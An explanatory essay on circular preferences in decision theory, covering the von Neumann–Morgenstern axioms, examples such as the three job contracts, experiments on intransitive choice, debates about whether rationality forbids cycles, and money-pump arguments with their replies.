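# Circular preferences and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: repair the preference or give up the framework?

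## The four axioms and how a circular preference breaks them

A person has a circular (or cyclic) preference if they strictly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time, or if their preferences form a longer loop of this kind. Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational preference in decision theory, rules out such cycles. It rests on four conditions that go back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published their version in 1944. An agent can find all four convincing and still discover a cycle among its own preferences. Something then has to change, and philosophers disagree about whether it should be the preference, the description of the options, or the condition that rules out cycles.

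### Preferences between lotteries

In this theory, an outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as an even chance of a week in Rome or a week at home. A sure thing is a lottery with a single outcome at probability 1, so the theory covers job contracts and cups of coffee as well as gambles.

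The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≿ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines two other relations in terms of it. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, and is indifferent between them (X ∼ Y) when both hold. When neither holds, there is what the philosopher Johan Gustafsson calls a preferential gap in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A gap differs from indifference in how a small improvement affects the choice. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever comes with an extra dollar, while someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to after a dollar is added to one.

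The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are four conditions on these relations. Gustafsson gives an everyday violation of each.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both. A person with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange violates it.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Take a coffee drinker who cares only about taste and likes it sweet. He cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but he can tell one from three. He is indifferent at each small step and yet prefers three lumps to one.
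- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then the agent also prefers a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance p of Y, and otherwise Z. This holds for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone violates it who prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both sides.
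- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y. Someone violates it who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however small, for the sake of the second bar.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth axiom, Reduction, under which a lottery whose prizes are lotteries counts as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. Gustafsson instead treats this equality as part of the ordinary algebra of combining lotteries.

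Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the axioms to numbers. An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function u, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

and X ≿ Y holds if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). The agent need not have these numbers in mind or calculate anything. It is enough that its preferences have the right structure.

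The utility numbers represent the relative sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If they have utilities 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must have utility 4. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

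### Why no utility function fits a cycle

For an agent with A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, a utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. Ivan Moscati recounts in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004) that the mathematician Kenneth May used this argument in 1954 and concluded that utility has no legitimate use where transitivity fails. The argument relies only on the order of the numbers, so it holds even when A, B and C are all certain outcomes. The agent therefore has no ranking of the three from best to worst, let alone a utility scale on which the differences are meaningful.

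A circular preference violates transitivity. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, the first two preferences imply A ≿ B and B ≿ C. Transitivity then gives A ≿ C, which contradicts C ≻ A. Applying transitivity repeatedly produces the same contradiction in a longer loop.

Given completeness, every violation of transitivity produces a loop of at-least-as-good preferences with a strict step in it. Suppose that X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z hold but X ≿ Z does not. By completeness, Z ≿ X, and because X ≿ Z fails, this preference is strict, so Z ≻ X. The result is the loop Z ≻ X ≿ Y ≿ Z. The loop need not be a strict cycle. For the coffee drinker, it is three lumps ≻ one lump ∼ two lumps ∼ three lumps. Without completeness the derivation fails, since the agent may not rank X and Z at all.

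Gustafsson also shows how to get from such a loop to a fully strict cycle. Relabel it as A ≻ B ≿ C ≿ A, and take three events, each with some positive probability, of which exactly one will occur. Then consider three gambles on them:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

Under event 1, gamble 1 gives A and gamble 2 gives B, and A is strictly better than B. Under the other two events, gamble 1 gives something at least as good as gamble 2 does. An agent who follows the dominance principle, preferring any gamble that is never worse and sometimes better, must therefore prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. By the same reasoning, the agent must prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. So anyone with complete preferences who accepts this principle and violates transitivity is committed to a strict cycle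 over gambles, even if only one of their preferences among the original options was strict.

### The three contracts

The best-known example of a strict cycle comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). A department head offers Mr. S. three jobs. Job A is a full professorship at $5,000, job B an associate professorship at $5,500, and job C an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers A to B because the higher rank outweighs the $500 loss of salary, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary is enough to outweigh rank.

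Davidson and colleagues conceded that each of these reasons may be a good one taken singly. Their complaint was about the set: whichever contract Mr. S. takes, there is another that he prefers to it. (Gustafsson's dean turns this to profit, charging $20 a swap until the professor holds contract A again.)

Suppose also that the professor prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2 and C to A by 1, in some unit of how much each comparison matters to him. Neither version of the story includes these figures. They cannot be differences in utility, because A would then be ahead of C by 5, whereas the professor puts C ahead of A by 1. They describe three separate comparisons, of which the preference for C over A is the weakest.

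### How cycles arise

Majority rule is one source of circular preferences. Even if every voter's preferences are transitive, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, as voting theorists have known since the eighteenth century. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that the same thing can happen within one person who judges options by several criteria.

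May tested the idea on 62 college students, who chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) reproduces the descriptions. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and C was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Seventeen students had circular preferences, and all seventeen chose A over B, B over C and C over A. May took this as a sign that they were picking whichever candidate won on two of the three criteria. The other 45 ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

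It is debatable how much such results prove. Moscati describes a later experiment in which the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students to pick the more serious crime in every pair from a list of 13, then repeated the exercise two months later. Rose counted 341 circular patterns in the first round and 336 in the second. But over 90 percent of the first-round patterns did not recur, and he attributed those to carelessness. The rest involved crimes that the students had ranked close together, so a forced choice between them could go either way. May's seventeen are harder to attribute to carelessness, which would probably have produced a few cycles in the opposite direction. Still, May's students were choosing among imaginary spouses, and he did not let them declare a tie.

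Cycles also come from differences too small to notice or bother with. If the coffee drinker now prefers less sugar, for his health, whenever he cannot taste a difference, he prefers one lump to two and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one and three, and his sweet tooth still makes him prefer three.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an employer with a similar rule. He hires the more intelligent candidate unless two IQ scores are so close that the gap means little, and then he hires the more experienced one. The candidates have an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, 117 and three years, and 120 and none. If a gap of three points counts as negligible, the employer prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. (Bar-Hillel and Margalit set the limit at "less than three" points, but the cycle needs a gap of exactly three to count as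 negligible.) The rule is a sensible response to unreliable tests, and it looks perverse only when all three candidates apply. The professor's cycle arises in much the same way, because he twice gives up $500 for higher rank but won't give up the combined $1,000.

### A cycle is not a change over time

Wanting one thing now and its opposite later is not a circular preference, even if the pattern repeats, because the person never holds both preferences at once. An online discussion of the VNM theorem gives the example of a couple who undress every evening to make love and get dressed again afterwards. If each change of clothes cost them a cent, they would end the evening two cents poorer but have had the evening they wanted. Someone with a circular preference who pays a cent for each of three swaps ends up with the thing he started with, three cents poorer, without having enjoyed anything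 in between.

Davidson and colleagues handled such cases by counting an option at two different times as two options. If someone prefers x to y and y to z today, and z to x tomorrow, then today's x and tomorrow's x are different options, x₁ and x₂. The preferences are then x₁ ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x₂, which is not circular.

This makes real cycles hard to establish from behaviour. People make choices one after another, so each choice could reflect a consistent ranking held only at that moment. Davidson and colleagues therefore found it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, and particular choices as evidence of it. They would have withdrawn their verdict on Mr. S. if they had learned that he changed his mind about A and C along the way. A man who longs for a relationship whenever he is single, and for freedom whenever he is in one, is a harder case. His behaviour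 alone doesn't show whether his tastes shift with his circumstances or he always wants both intimacy and freedom and feels more strongly the desire for whichever he lacks.

There is no such doubt about the professor, by stipulation. All three contracts are on the desk on the same afternoon, he has learned nothing new, and he holds all three preferences at once. If he also accepts the VNM axioms, his position is inconsistent, and he can resolve this in three ways. He can repair the preference by changing one or more of the comparisons until the cycle is gone. He can describe the options more finely, so that the full professorship he prefers to B is no longer the same option as the one he would give up for C. Or he can keep the cycle and give up transitivity.

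## What discovering the cycle settles and what it leaves open

The professor has found that no utility function fits his three preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not imply that he ought to change one of them.

### The theorem is a conditional

By the theorem, preferences have a utility function if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, informally describes people who "behave a certain way" as maximising the expected value of some function. The professor does not behave that way, so the theorem shows that his preferences have no utility function. It does not show whether that is a fault in him.

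The theorem supports advice only if one adds the premise that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not set out to defend that premise. The philosopher Jean Hampton notes in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* (1994) that they offered economists a predictive theory, which many later writers came to treat as an account of reason.

Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, examine the usual argument from theorems of this family. Its premises are that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms and that anyone whose preferences do so can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. Its conclusion is that we ought to maximise expected utility. They object that being representable as something is different from being it. A cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller,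 but it isn't one. Similarly, Jones prefers to pour his whisky down the sink, even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. He breaks no axiom as long as his preferences match those of some puritanical person who does maximise expected utility.

A defender can fall back on the claim that people ought to act *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only restates the premise that preferences should satisfy the axioms, so the theorem no longer contributes to the argument. If the professor asks why his preferences should be transitive, telling him that he would then have a utility function doesn't answer him unless he has some reason to want one.

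Making transitivity true by definition does not help either. If preferring A to B simply meant expecting more money from A, preferences would be transitive because amounts of money are. Ralph Wedgwood constructs this definition in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* in order to reject it. It would break the link between preference and rational choice, since people can rationally pay more for insurance than its expected payout, yet by this definition they would prefer not to. It would also misdescribe the professor, who would have to rank the assistant professorship first because it pays best.

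### Four items that cannot all stand

The professor's problem consists of three preferences and a demand:

1. He prefers A to B.
2. He prefers B to C.
3. He prefers C to A.
4. Strict preferences should be acyclic, meaning that they should never form a loop.

The demand is weaker than transitivity. The coffee drinker with the sweet tooth violates transitivity but meets this demand, because only one step in his loop is strict. Someone might reject transitivity because of his case and still think something is wrong with the professor's preferences.

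All four items can be true of the professor at once, just as a man can smoke while believing that nobody should, but he cannot keep all three preferences and also meet the demand. Dropping any one of the four items would remove the conflict. Without the preference for C over A, for example, he is left with A ≻ B ≻ C and no loop. (To satisfy all the VNM axioms, he would also have to prefer A to C, because indifference between them would still clash with his other two preferences.) Logic alone gives him no reason to drop one item rather than another, though he may have other reasons, such as how strongly he holds each preference or how sure he is of the axiom.

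One participant in a LessWrong discussion thought that the problem could not arise, because only people's statements of their preferences can be inconsistent. His example was someone who would rather have ice cream than have nobody get any, would rather everyone had some than have it alone, and yet would rather nobody had any than that everyone did. He called this nonsensical, since one outcome would be both strictly better and strictly worse than another. But this person does not rank any two of the outcomes both ways. That result appears only when the preferences are chained together, and chaining them assumes transitivity. A more modest version of the claim may be true in particular cases: people do misreport what they want, and reflection sometimes corrects them. Someone would still have to show that this had happened. (The statistician Leonard Savage took the different view that a preference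 can be real and still be an error.)

### Forbidding a combination

Philosophers who study rationality are familiar with this kind of conflict, such as that of a woman who believes she ought to see a doctor but does not intend to. On a "narrow-scope" reading, if she believes she ought to go, rationality requires her to intend to go. On a "wide-scope" reading, the requirement applies to the whole conditional, so it forbids having the belief without the intention. She can then comply either by forming the intention or by giving up the belief.

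In *Reasoning with Preferences?*, the philosopher John Broome states requirements on belief in the wide form. Rationality requires of people that, if they believe p and believe that p implies q, they believe q. Someone who finds q absurd may do better to stop believing p.

On the narrow reading, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. Because a cycle has no first member, the same rule applies from any starting point. Someone who prefers B to C and C to A must not prefer A to B, and someone who prefers C to A and A to B must not prefer B to C. The narrow rule therefore prohibits all three preferences, although giving up any one would be enough to break the cycle. The wide rule prohibits only holding all three together, which fits the case better and leaves open which one should be given up.

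As Fink explains in *The Property of Rationality*, Broome argues that whether someone is fully rational doesn't depend on which scope the requirements have, so a closer look at what makes a person rational won't settle the matter. On both readings, the woman falls short exactly when she has the belief and lacks the intention. The professor also falls short on both readings, which doesn't help identify which preference is to blame.

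He may not be able to remove the cycle by reasoning either. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, distinguish consistency requirements, which forbid holding certain attitudes together, from closedness requirements, which require anyone who holds certain attitudes to hold a further one. Suppose the professor reasons from A ≻ B and B ≻ C to a new preference for A over C. He has added the preference that closedness requires, but he still prefers C over A, so he now ranks the same two contracts both ways. He can become consistent only by giving up a preference, which this inference does not make him do.

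### Are preferences "up for grabs"?

In 2018, LessWrong users argued over whether people who violate the axioms have any reason to change. One suggested that they might want to become VNM agents to avoid spending all their time driving from San Francisco to San Diego to New York and back to San Francisco.

Said Achmiz replied with a forum saying, "the utility function is not up for grabs", which means that a theory of rationality should take what a person values as given. In that case, he wrote, his *lack* of a utility function wasn't up for grabs either. He found it very strange to tell people to change their preferences in order to be rational, "when the whole point of (instrumental) rationality is to satisfy my preferences". Instrumental rationality means choosing suitable ways to pursue one's ends, whatever they are. He also pointed out that real people do not drive in circles. If the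 trip stood for some subtler inconsistency, he expected more disagreement about whether it was irrational.

Achmiz also denied that making decisions requires a complete ranking. Someone can prefer B, C and D to A even if B, C and D form a cycle. If the professor prefers each of the three contracts to unemployment, his only alternative, he knows that he should sign one of them.

Another participant suggested using a utility function as an approximation. For example, assigning 3, 2 and 1 to the professor's contracts A, B and C gets two of his preferences right and one wrong. Achmiz answered that a person would have to either follow the function over his own preferences, which seemed unmotivated, or check it against them, which made it pointless. The other participant thought some errors were worth accepting because comparing options takes effort. That is a fair point when there are thousands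 of options, but the professor has already compared all three contracts.

Achmiz's reply is a good answer to anyone who treats the theorem itself as a reason to change preferences, but it is less help to the professor. Whichever contract he considers, he prefers another, so an adviser who wanted only to satisfy the professor's preferences could not tell him which to sign.

Achmiz would not defend the professor's cycle either. In the same comment he granted that it is relatively easy to argue that violating transitivity is irrational. Elsewhere he called transitivity "intuitively and obviously normative", the only one of the four axioms he described that way, and said he could see no good reason for preferences that remain intransitive on reflection. He rejects only independence and continuity for himself. So he does think that a person with a cycle should change something to be rational,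 which is the kind of advice he had called strange.

### Where a ban on cycles could come from

David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme from moderate Humeans. Extreme Humeans hold only that no preference can be irrational. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but think some patterns of preference are irrational. They hold that preferences about means should fit preferences about their results, and that preferences should be consistent with one another, which includes being transitive. Achmiz's reply sounds like extreme Humeanism, but he agrees with moderate Humeans about transitivity.

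A moderate Humean can require people to avoid cycles, though an extreme Humean cannot. The wide-scope form of the requirement suits the moderate because it rules out a combination of preferences without ruling out any one of them. But the moderate has to explain where the requirement comes from. It does not obviously come from the professor's ends, since they produced the cycle, and he may not also want to be consistent. If he does, avoiding cycles is a means to that end, but people who don't want to be consistent are free to ignore the advice. An instrumentalist could instead try to show that a cycle will make him lose something else he wants, such as money. Unless an argument of that sort succeeds, anyone who insists on acyclicity is accepting a norm on ends that does not derive from those ends.

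Hampton finds the same division among interpreters of expected-utility theory. Some, like the philosopher David Gauthier, take it to mean that reason's only role is instrumental. Savage's work suggests that it is a formal account of reasoning, not an instrumental one. Johanna Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* likewise separates a theory of taking the means to one's ends from a theory of having coherent ends. A ban on cycles fits more easily into the theory of coherent ends. Even there the demand is limited, because it leaves the professor free to care about rank or salary as much as he likes.

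In her book *The Authority of Reason*, Hampton goes further and attacks the assumption that instrumental reasons need no objective authority. Rationalists argue along these lines that "take the means to your ends" is supposed to bind everyone, whatever they want, so its authority cannot come from a particular desire. Someone who accepts this norm already accepts one that doesn't depend on desire, and so cannot dismiss acyclicity just because it doesn't depend on desire either. Defenders of instrumental reason answer that their norm is no more mysterious than the norms of deductive reasoning. That may be so, but a moderate Humean can make the same comparison to defend consistency. The rationalist argument removes one objection to a ban on cycles but does not establish the ban.

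Broome doubts that moderate Humeanism is stable, because people who may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like can always deny that their preferences are circular. Mamou (2017), in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, thinks it survives this objection, since decision theory presupposes a description of the outcomes that already captures everything relevant to the agent.

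### Leaving the framework by degrees

If the professor keeps his circular preferences and drops the demand that rules them out, he need not give up the rest of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) does not include circular preferences among its four major challenges to expected-utility theory, which are infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. It also lists alternative theories that try to do better.

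Achmiz's best-known example concerns continuity. He would accept the deaths of any number of chickens rather than any probability, however small, of his grandmother's death. No single scale of utility can represent this preference, but a "lexicographic" theory can. It compares options on the grandmother's survival first and uses the chickens only to break ties, which gives up continuity but keeps transitivity. A critic objected that almost every action slightly affects the grandmother's chances, so the chickens would never count. Achmiz answered that people cannot base choices on probabilities that small.

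Giving up transitivity does more damage to expected utility theory than giving up completeness. Wedgwood classes transitivity and independence as coherence axioms, which follow from the claim that rational preferences maximise expected utility, so anyone who rejects either axiom must also reject that claim. He calls completeness a structure axiom, meaning that the proof of the theorem requires it but the claim may not. If strength of preference is a real psychological quantity, a utility function might measure it even in someone whose preferences are incomplete.

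Still, a cycle is compatible with the other three VNM axioms. To see this, take two lotteries X and Y over the contracts. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that X gives to A, B and C, minus the probabilities that Y gives them. Now imagine an agent who strictly prefers X to Y exactly when

(a − b)(b − c)(c − a) > 0,

and is indifferent when the product is zero. Comparing A with B for certain gives a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0. The product is 2, so A ≻ B, and the same calculation gives B ≻ C and C ≻ A. Completeness holds because swapping X and Y reverses the sign of the product. Independence holds because mixing a third lottery into both sides shrinks a, b and c by the same factor, which leaves the sign alone. Continuity holds because a tiny change in the probabilities changes the product only slightly, which is too little to overturn a strict preference.

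Nobody would recommend this rule, and anyone who has a strict cycle and keeps independence in full will prefer another lottery to whichever one they choose. Every lottery over the three contracts gives some probability to at least one of them. If it gives some to B, then by independence, moving that probability to A makes the lottery strictly better. Likewise, B can replace C, and C can replace A. If the professor wants to keep his cycle and still find a lottery over the contracts that he would not trade for another, he will have to weaken independence as well.

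## The money-pump argument for repairing the preference

If the professor's cycle could make him lose something else he wants, he would have a reason to repair it even if he did not care about being consistent. The money-pump argument is meant to supply that reason. In a money pump, as Gustafsson defines it, an otherwise rational agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers it would face.

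The argument has two steps, and Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that both are disputed. The first is that an agent with a strict cycle can be exploited, and the second is that an agent who can be exploited cannot be rational. The classic pump covers only strict cycles, so it doesn't apply to the coffee drinker who is indifferent between one lump and two. One way to extend it to him is to offer him trades between gambles, like the three that turned his loop into a strict cycle.

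### The standard pump

The professor holds contract A, the full professorship at $5,000. Let A− be the same contract minus a payment of $20. He prefers A to A−, because he would rather keep the money, and A− to B, because $20 is too little to make him accept the lower rank. The dean now makes three offers:

1. C in exchange for A. The professor prefers the higher salary and accepts.
2. B in exchange for C. He prefers the higher rank and accepts.
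3. A− in exchange for B. He prefers the higher rank even at a cost of $20, and accepts.

He has contract A again and is $20 poorer. If he had refused the first offer, he would have kept both the contract and the money. (The dean in the original story charges for every swap, but one payment is enough for the argument.)

The pump assumes that a strict preference is always worth some payment. Otherwise the professor could prefer A to B and still refuse to pay a cent to swap B for A. Gustafsson states the assumption without mentioning money: if someone prefers X to Y, there is a version of X that is worse in some respect they care about, the same in every other respect, and still preferred to Y. Someone who doesn't care about money can give it away without being irrational, so an exploiter would have to take something that person does care about. The assumption could fail for someone who cares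 only about things that come in smallest units, such as pennies, and who prefers X to Y by less than one unit. The exploiter could then ask them to accept a small chance of losing a penny. The professor's preferences involve differences of $500 and $1,000, so $20 should not change them.

In this story he treats each offer as if it were the last. Making a plan at the start might not help. He might plan to accept two swaps to get B, and then find at the third offer that he would rather have A−.

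### Looking ahead

The argument requires the professor to know about all three offers from the start. If the dean alone knew about them, the professor's loss might show only that the dean was better informed. But a professor who knows the offers can use backward induction, which means working out what he would do at the last step and reasoning back from there.

At the third offer, he would take A− over B. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore lead to A−, while refusing would leave him with C. He prefers C to A−, so he would refuse. At the first offer, accepting leads to C and refusing leaves him with A. He prefers C to A, so he accepts. He makes one swap, ends up with C, the assistant professorship, and pays nothing.

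Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way round this in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). His exploiter makes three offers in all, repeating any that the professor refuses. At the third offer, the professor will accept whatever swap is proposed. If he holds C at the second offer, he will therefore end up with A− if he accepts and B if he refuses. If he still holds A at the second offer, he will end up with B if he accepts and C if he refuses. He prefers to accept in both cases. At the first offer, then, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so he accepts, makes all three swaps and pays his $20.

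This reasoning assumes that the professor would keep choosing rationally, and expect to, even after an irrational choice. Suppose instead he thinks that accepting the first swap would be a mistake, and that he would then make more mistakes and end up with C. If he also expects to end up with B by refusing, he should refuse. His pessimism is consistent, because he predicts mistakes only after a first mistake that he does not make.

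### A simpler pump

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem by having the exploiter ask for the money first. The professor holds A, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping if the professor accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts | What he expects if he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 and keep A | A− | B |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | C |
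| 3. Swap A for C | C | A |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At the third offer, he prefers C to A and would accept. At the second, refusing would lead to C, and he prefers B, so he would accept. At the first, refusing would lead to B, and he prefers A−, so he accepts. He pays the dean $20 for a contract he already had, although he could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

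Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show that the argument does not require the agent to trust himself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse both of the first two offers. He would then reach the third offer without having made a mistake, so he would choose rationally there and take C. Foreseeing this at the second offer, he should have taken B, so refusing that offer was irrational. Now suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. He would then take B at the second. But he prefers A− to B, so he should have paid for A− at the first offer.

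The same method works on longer cycles, and it can cost the professor more than $20. If a one-cent difference would never change the professor's preferences, however much he had already lost, the dean can prepare a very long list of offers, each costing a cent less than the one before. The first is to keep contract A for $1,000,000.02, two hundred years of his salary, and by the same reasoning the professor accepts it. Gustafsson does not think the size of the loss matters, since paying anything for something one could have kept for free shows that something is wrong.

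The dean can start from any of the three contracts. If the professor held B, the dean would ask him to pay to keep it, then offer C and then A. So even if the money pump shows that the professor should break the cycle, it does not show which preference he should change.

### The premises

Gustafsson needs several assumptions to get from this story to a ban on all cycles:

- A strict preference is worth some payment.
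- The agent chooses rationally, and trusts itself to do so, at every step that it can reach without an irrational choice.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on, and not on options that have already gone. He calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something when one could have kept it for free by walking away from every offer. He calls this the Principle of Unexploitability.
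- The situation is possible. The options must be able to come up in the required order, with the agent's preferences unchanged throughout.
- If a set of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, rationality rules out those preferences in every situation.

The last premise addresses the objection that people will probably never meet such a dean. Gustafsson's idea is that whether someone is rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet. He is not arguing that cycles are likely to be expensive. An adviser concerned only with the professor's bank balance, by contrast, would have to estimate how many such deans there are.

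Some critics accept that the professor pays but deny that this reflects badly on his preferences. At the first offer he cannot guarantee that he will keep A, because he cannot control his later choices, so paying is the best he can do. The philosopher Brian Hedden compares such cases with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose rationally and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Similarly, the professor could be rational at each step while the whole series goes badly. Gustafsson replies that the prisoners' trouble arises from wanting different things, whereas the professor wants the same things at every step and knows what he chose earlier. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given the cycle, but he blames the cycle because it prevents the professor from relying on himself to keep A.

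### Sticking to a plan

The professor would keep A for free if he decided at the start to refuse all three offers and then did so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. A contributor to the forum discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* recommends it to someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The contributor says this person should look over all the possible endings, pick one in which nobody has exploited them, and stick to the plan for reaching it, even if they have to choose something they like less along the way.

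Gustafsson distinguishes several ways the professor could stick to his plan, and what happens to the cycle depends on which one he uses. In one, making the plan changes his preferences so that he prefers A to each of B, C and A−. He can then turn down the third offer without regret, but he no longer prefers C to A. Gustafsson counts this repair as a success for the money-pump argument, because the professor had to give up the cycle to escape the pump.

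Alternatively, making the plan could leave the professor unable to depart from it, like Odysseus tied to the mast. His preferences would still be cyclic, but his situation would be different, because he could now bind himself as well as accept or refuse each of the three offers. If binding himself costs enough, he will prefer not to do it and will face the same three offers unbound.

The professor might also come to care, for its own sake, about keeping to his plans or avoiding a money pump. C would then be redescribed as "C, having broken my plan", which he could like less than A. Gustafsson thinks this concern would be irrational here, because by the third offer the dean's request for $20 is in the past and gives the professor no reason to turn down C.

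Unlike all of these, the pizza eater's approach has the professor keep all three preferences and refuse C at the third offer, even though he still prefers it to A and nothing stops him taking it. Gustafsson calls this irrational. The descriptions of the contracts already include everything the professor cares about, so if he prefers C all things considered, he has no reason left to keep A. Following the plan does get him A, which is better than the A− he would have had without a plan, but that comparison mattered at the first offer, and at the third he is choosing between A and C.

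Defenders of resolute choice can reply that this begs the question. They think that a person can judge a plan as a whole and has reason to carry out a good one, which Decision-Tree Separability denies. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but argues that rationality does not require people to be resolute, because its requirements on action are local. Gustafsson needs the stronger claim that refusing C is irrational. If resoluteness is merely optional, a professor with cyclic preferences can rationally keep his $20, so his preferences do not force him to pay. This stronger claim is the weakest step in Gustafsson's argument, since people do sometimes carry out a plan because they decided on it. Still, a professor who escapes in this way can keep his preference for C over A only if he does not act on it.

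### Refusing to go round the loop

A LessWrong post, *Circular preferences don't lead to getting money pumped*, suggests that an agent with circular preferences can avoid being money-pumped just by noticing the pattern. In its example, an agent is willing to give one unit of X for 0.9 of Y, one of Y for 0.9 of Z, and one of Z for 0.9 of X. If someone offers 0.95 each time, three trades turn one unit of X into about 0.86. An agent that foresees this will refuse the first trade or, if it can commit to stopping, make only one.

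One commenter replied that a person who refuses 0.95 of Y for X does not really value X at 0.9 of Y. On this view, anyone who turns down every trade that could form part of a losing circle will end up trading only at rates that are not circular, so refusing the trades repairs the preference. Another commenter thought that a preference between X and Y should mean what someone would pick if offered just those two, in which case the cycle survives. Gustafsson's view is closer to the second commenter's. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank options mentally when comparing them, so the professor can refuse to swap A for C while still ranking C higher.

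If the cycle survives, watching for loops is not a full defence. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, the professor pays at the first offer and never goes round a loop. Another comment on the post describes a pump with only one trade. Someone gives you X, Y or Z at random, then offers to swap it for the one you prefer to it, for a penny. The trade looks good whichever you received. But if you would always accept, you have the same one-in-three chance of ending up with each as before, and you are a penny poorer. The post's author had noticed that being willing to trade once would be a disadvantage in a case like this, and later concluded that what an agent with circular preferences would do is not well defined.

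The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a more careful rule, self-regulation. Under this rule, agents should avoid, if they can, any choice that may lead to a result they would not have picked from everything available at the start. The professor would not have picked A− when he could have had A, so he should refuse to pay the $20. Gustafsson objects that the step-by-step argument for paying still applies to the professor. Gustafsson also constructs a money pump for people who follow the rule. With the three contracts, it works as follows.

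A draw will give the professor A, B or C with equal probability. Before the draw, the dean offers to make no further offers if the professor pays him $20. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer him after the draw, for $40, the contract he prefers to the one he drew. The professor knows that he would accept. Refusing therefore amounts to an equal chance of each contract minus $40, while paying now amounts to the same chances minus $20. He would have chosen the free draw over either, so self-regulation cannot help him avoid both, and he pays the $20, although he could have had the draw for nothing by refusing both offers.

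### Unlosing agents

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Expected utility, unlosing agents, and Pascal's mugging*, proposes an agent that has many incomplete and intransitive preferences and one rule, "don't lose pointlessly". A loss is pointless if it brings no benefit and no possibility of one. Armstrong's example is someone who prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person could take a taxi from San Francisco to Oakland and another to San Jose, then stay there after realising that the next ride would only lead back to San Francisco. Or they could notice the cycle at once and never leave.

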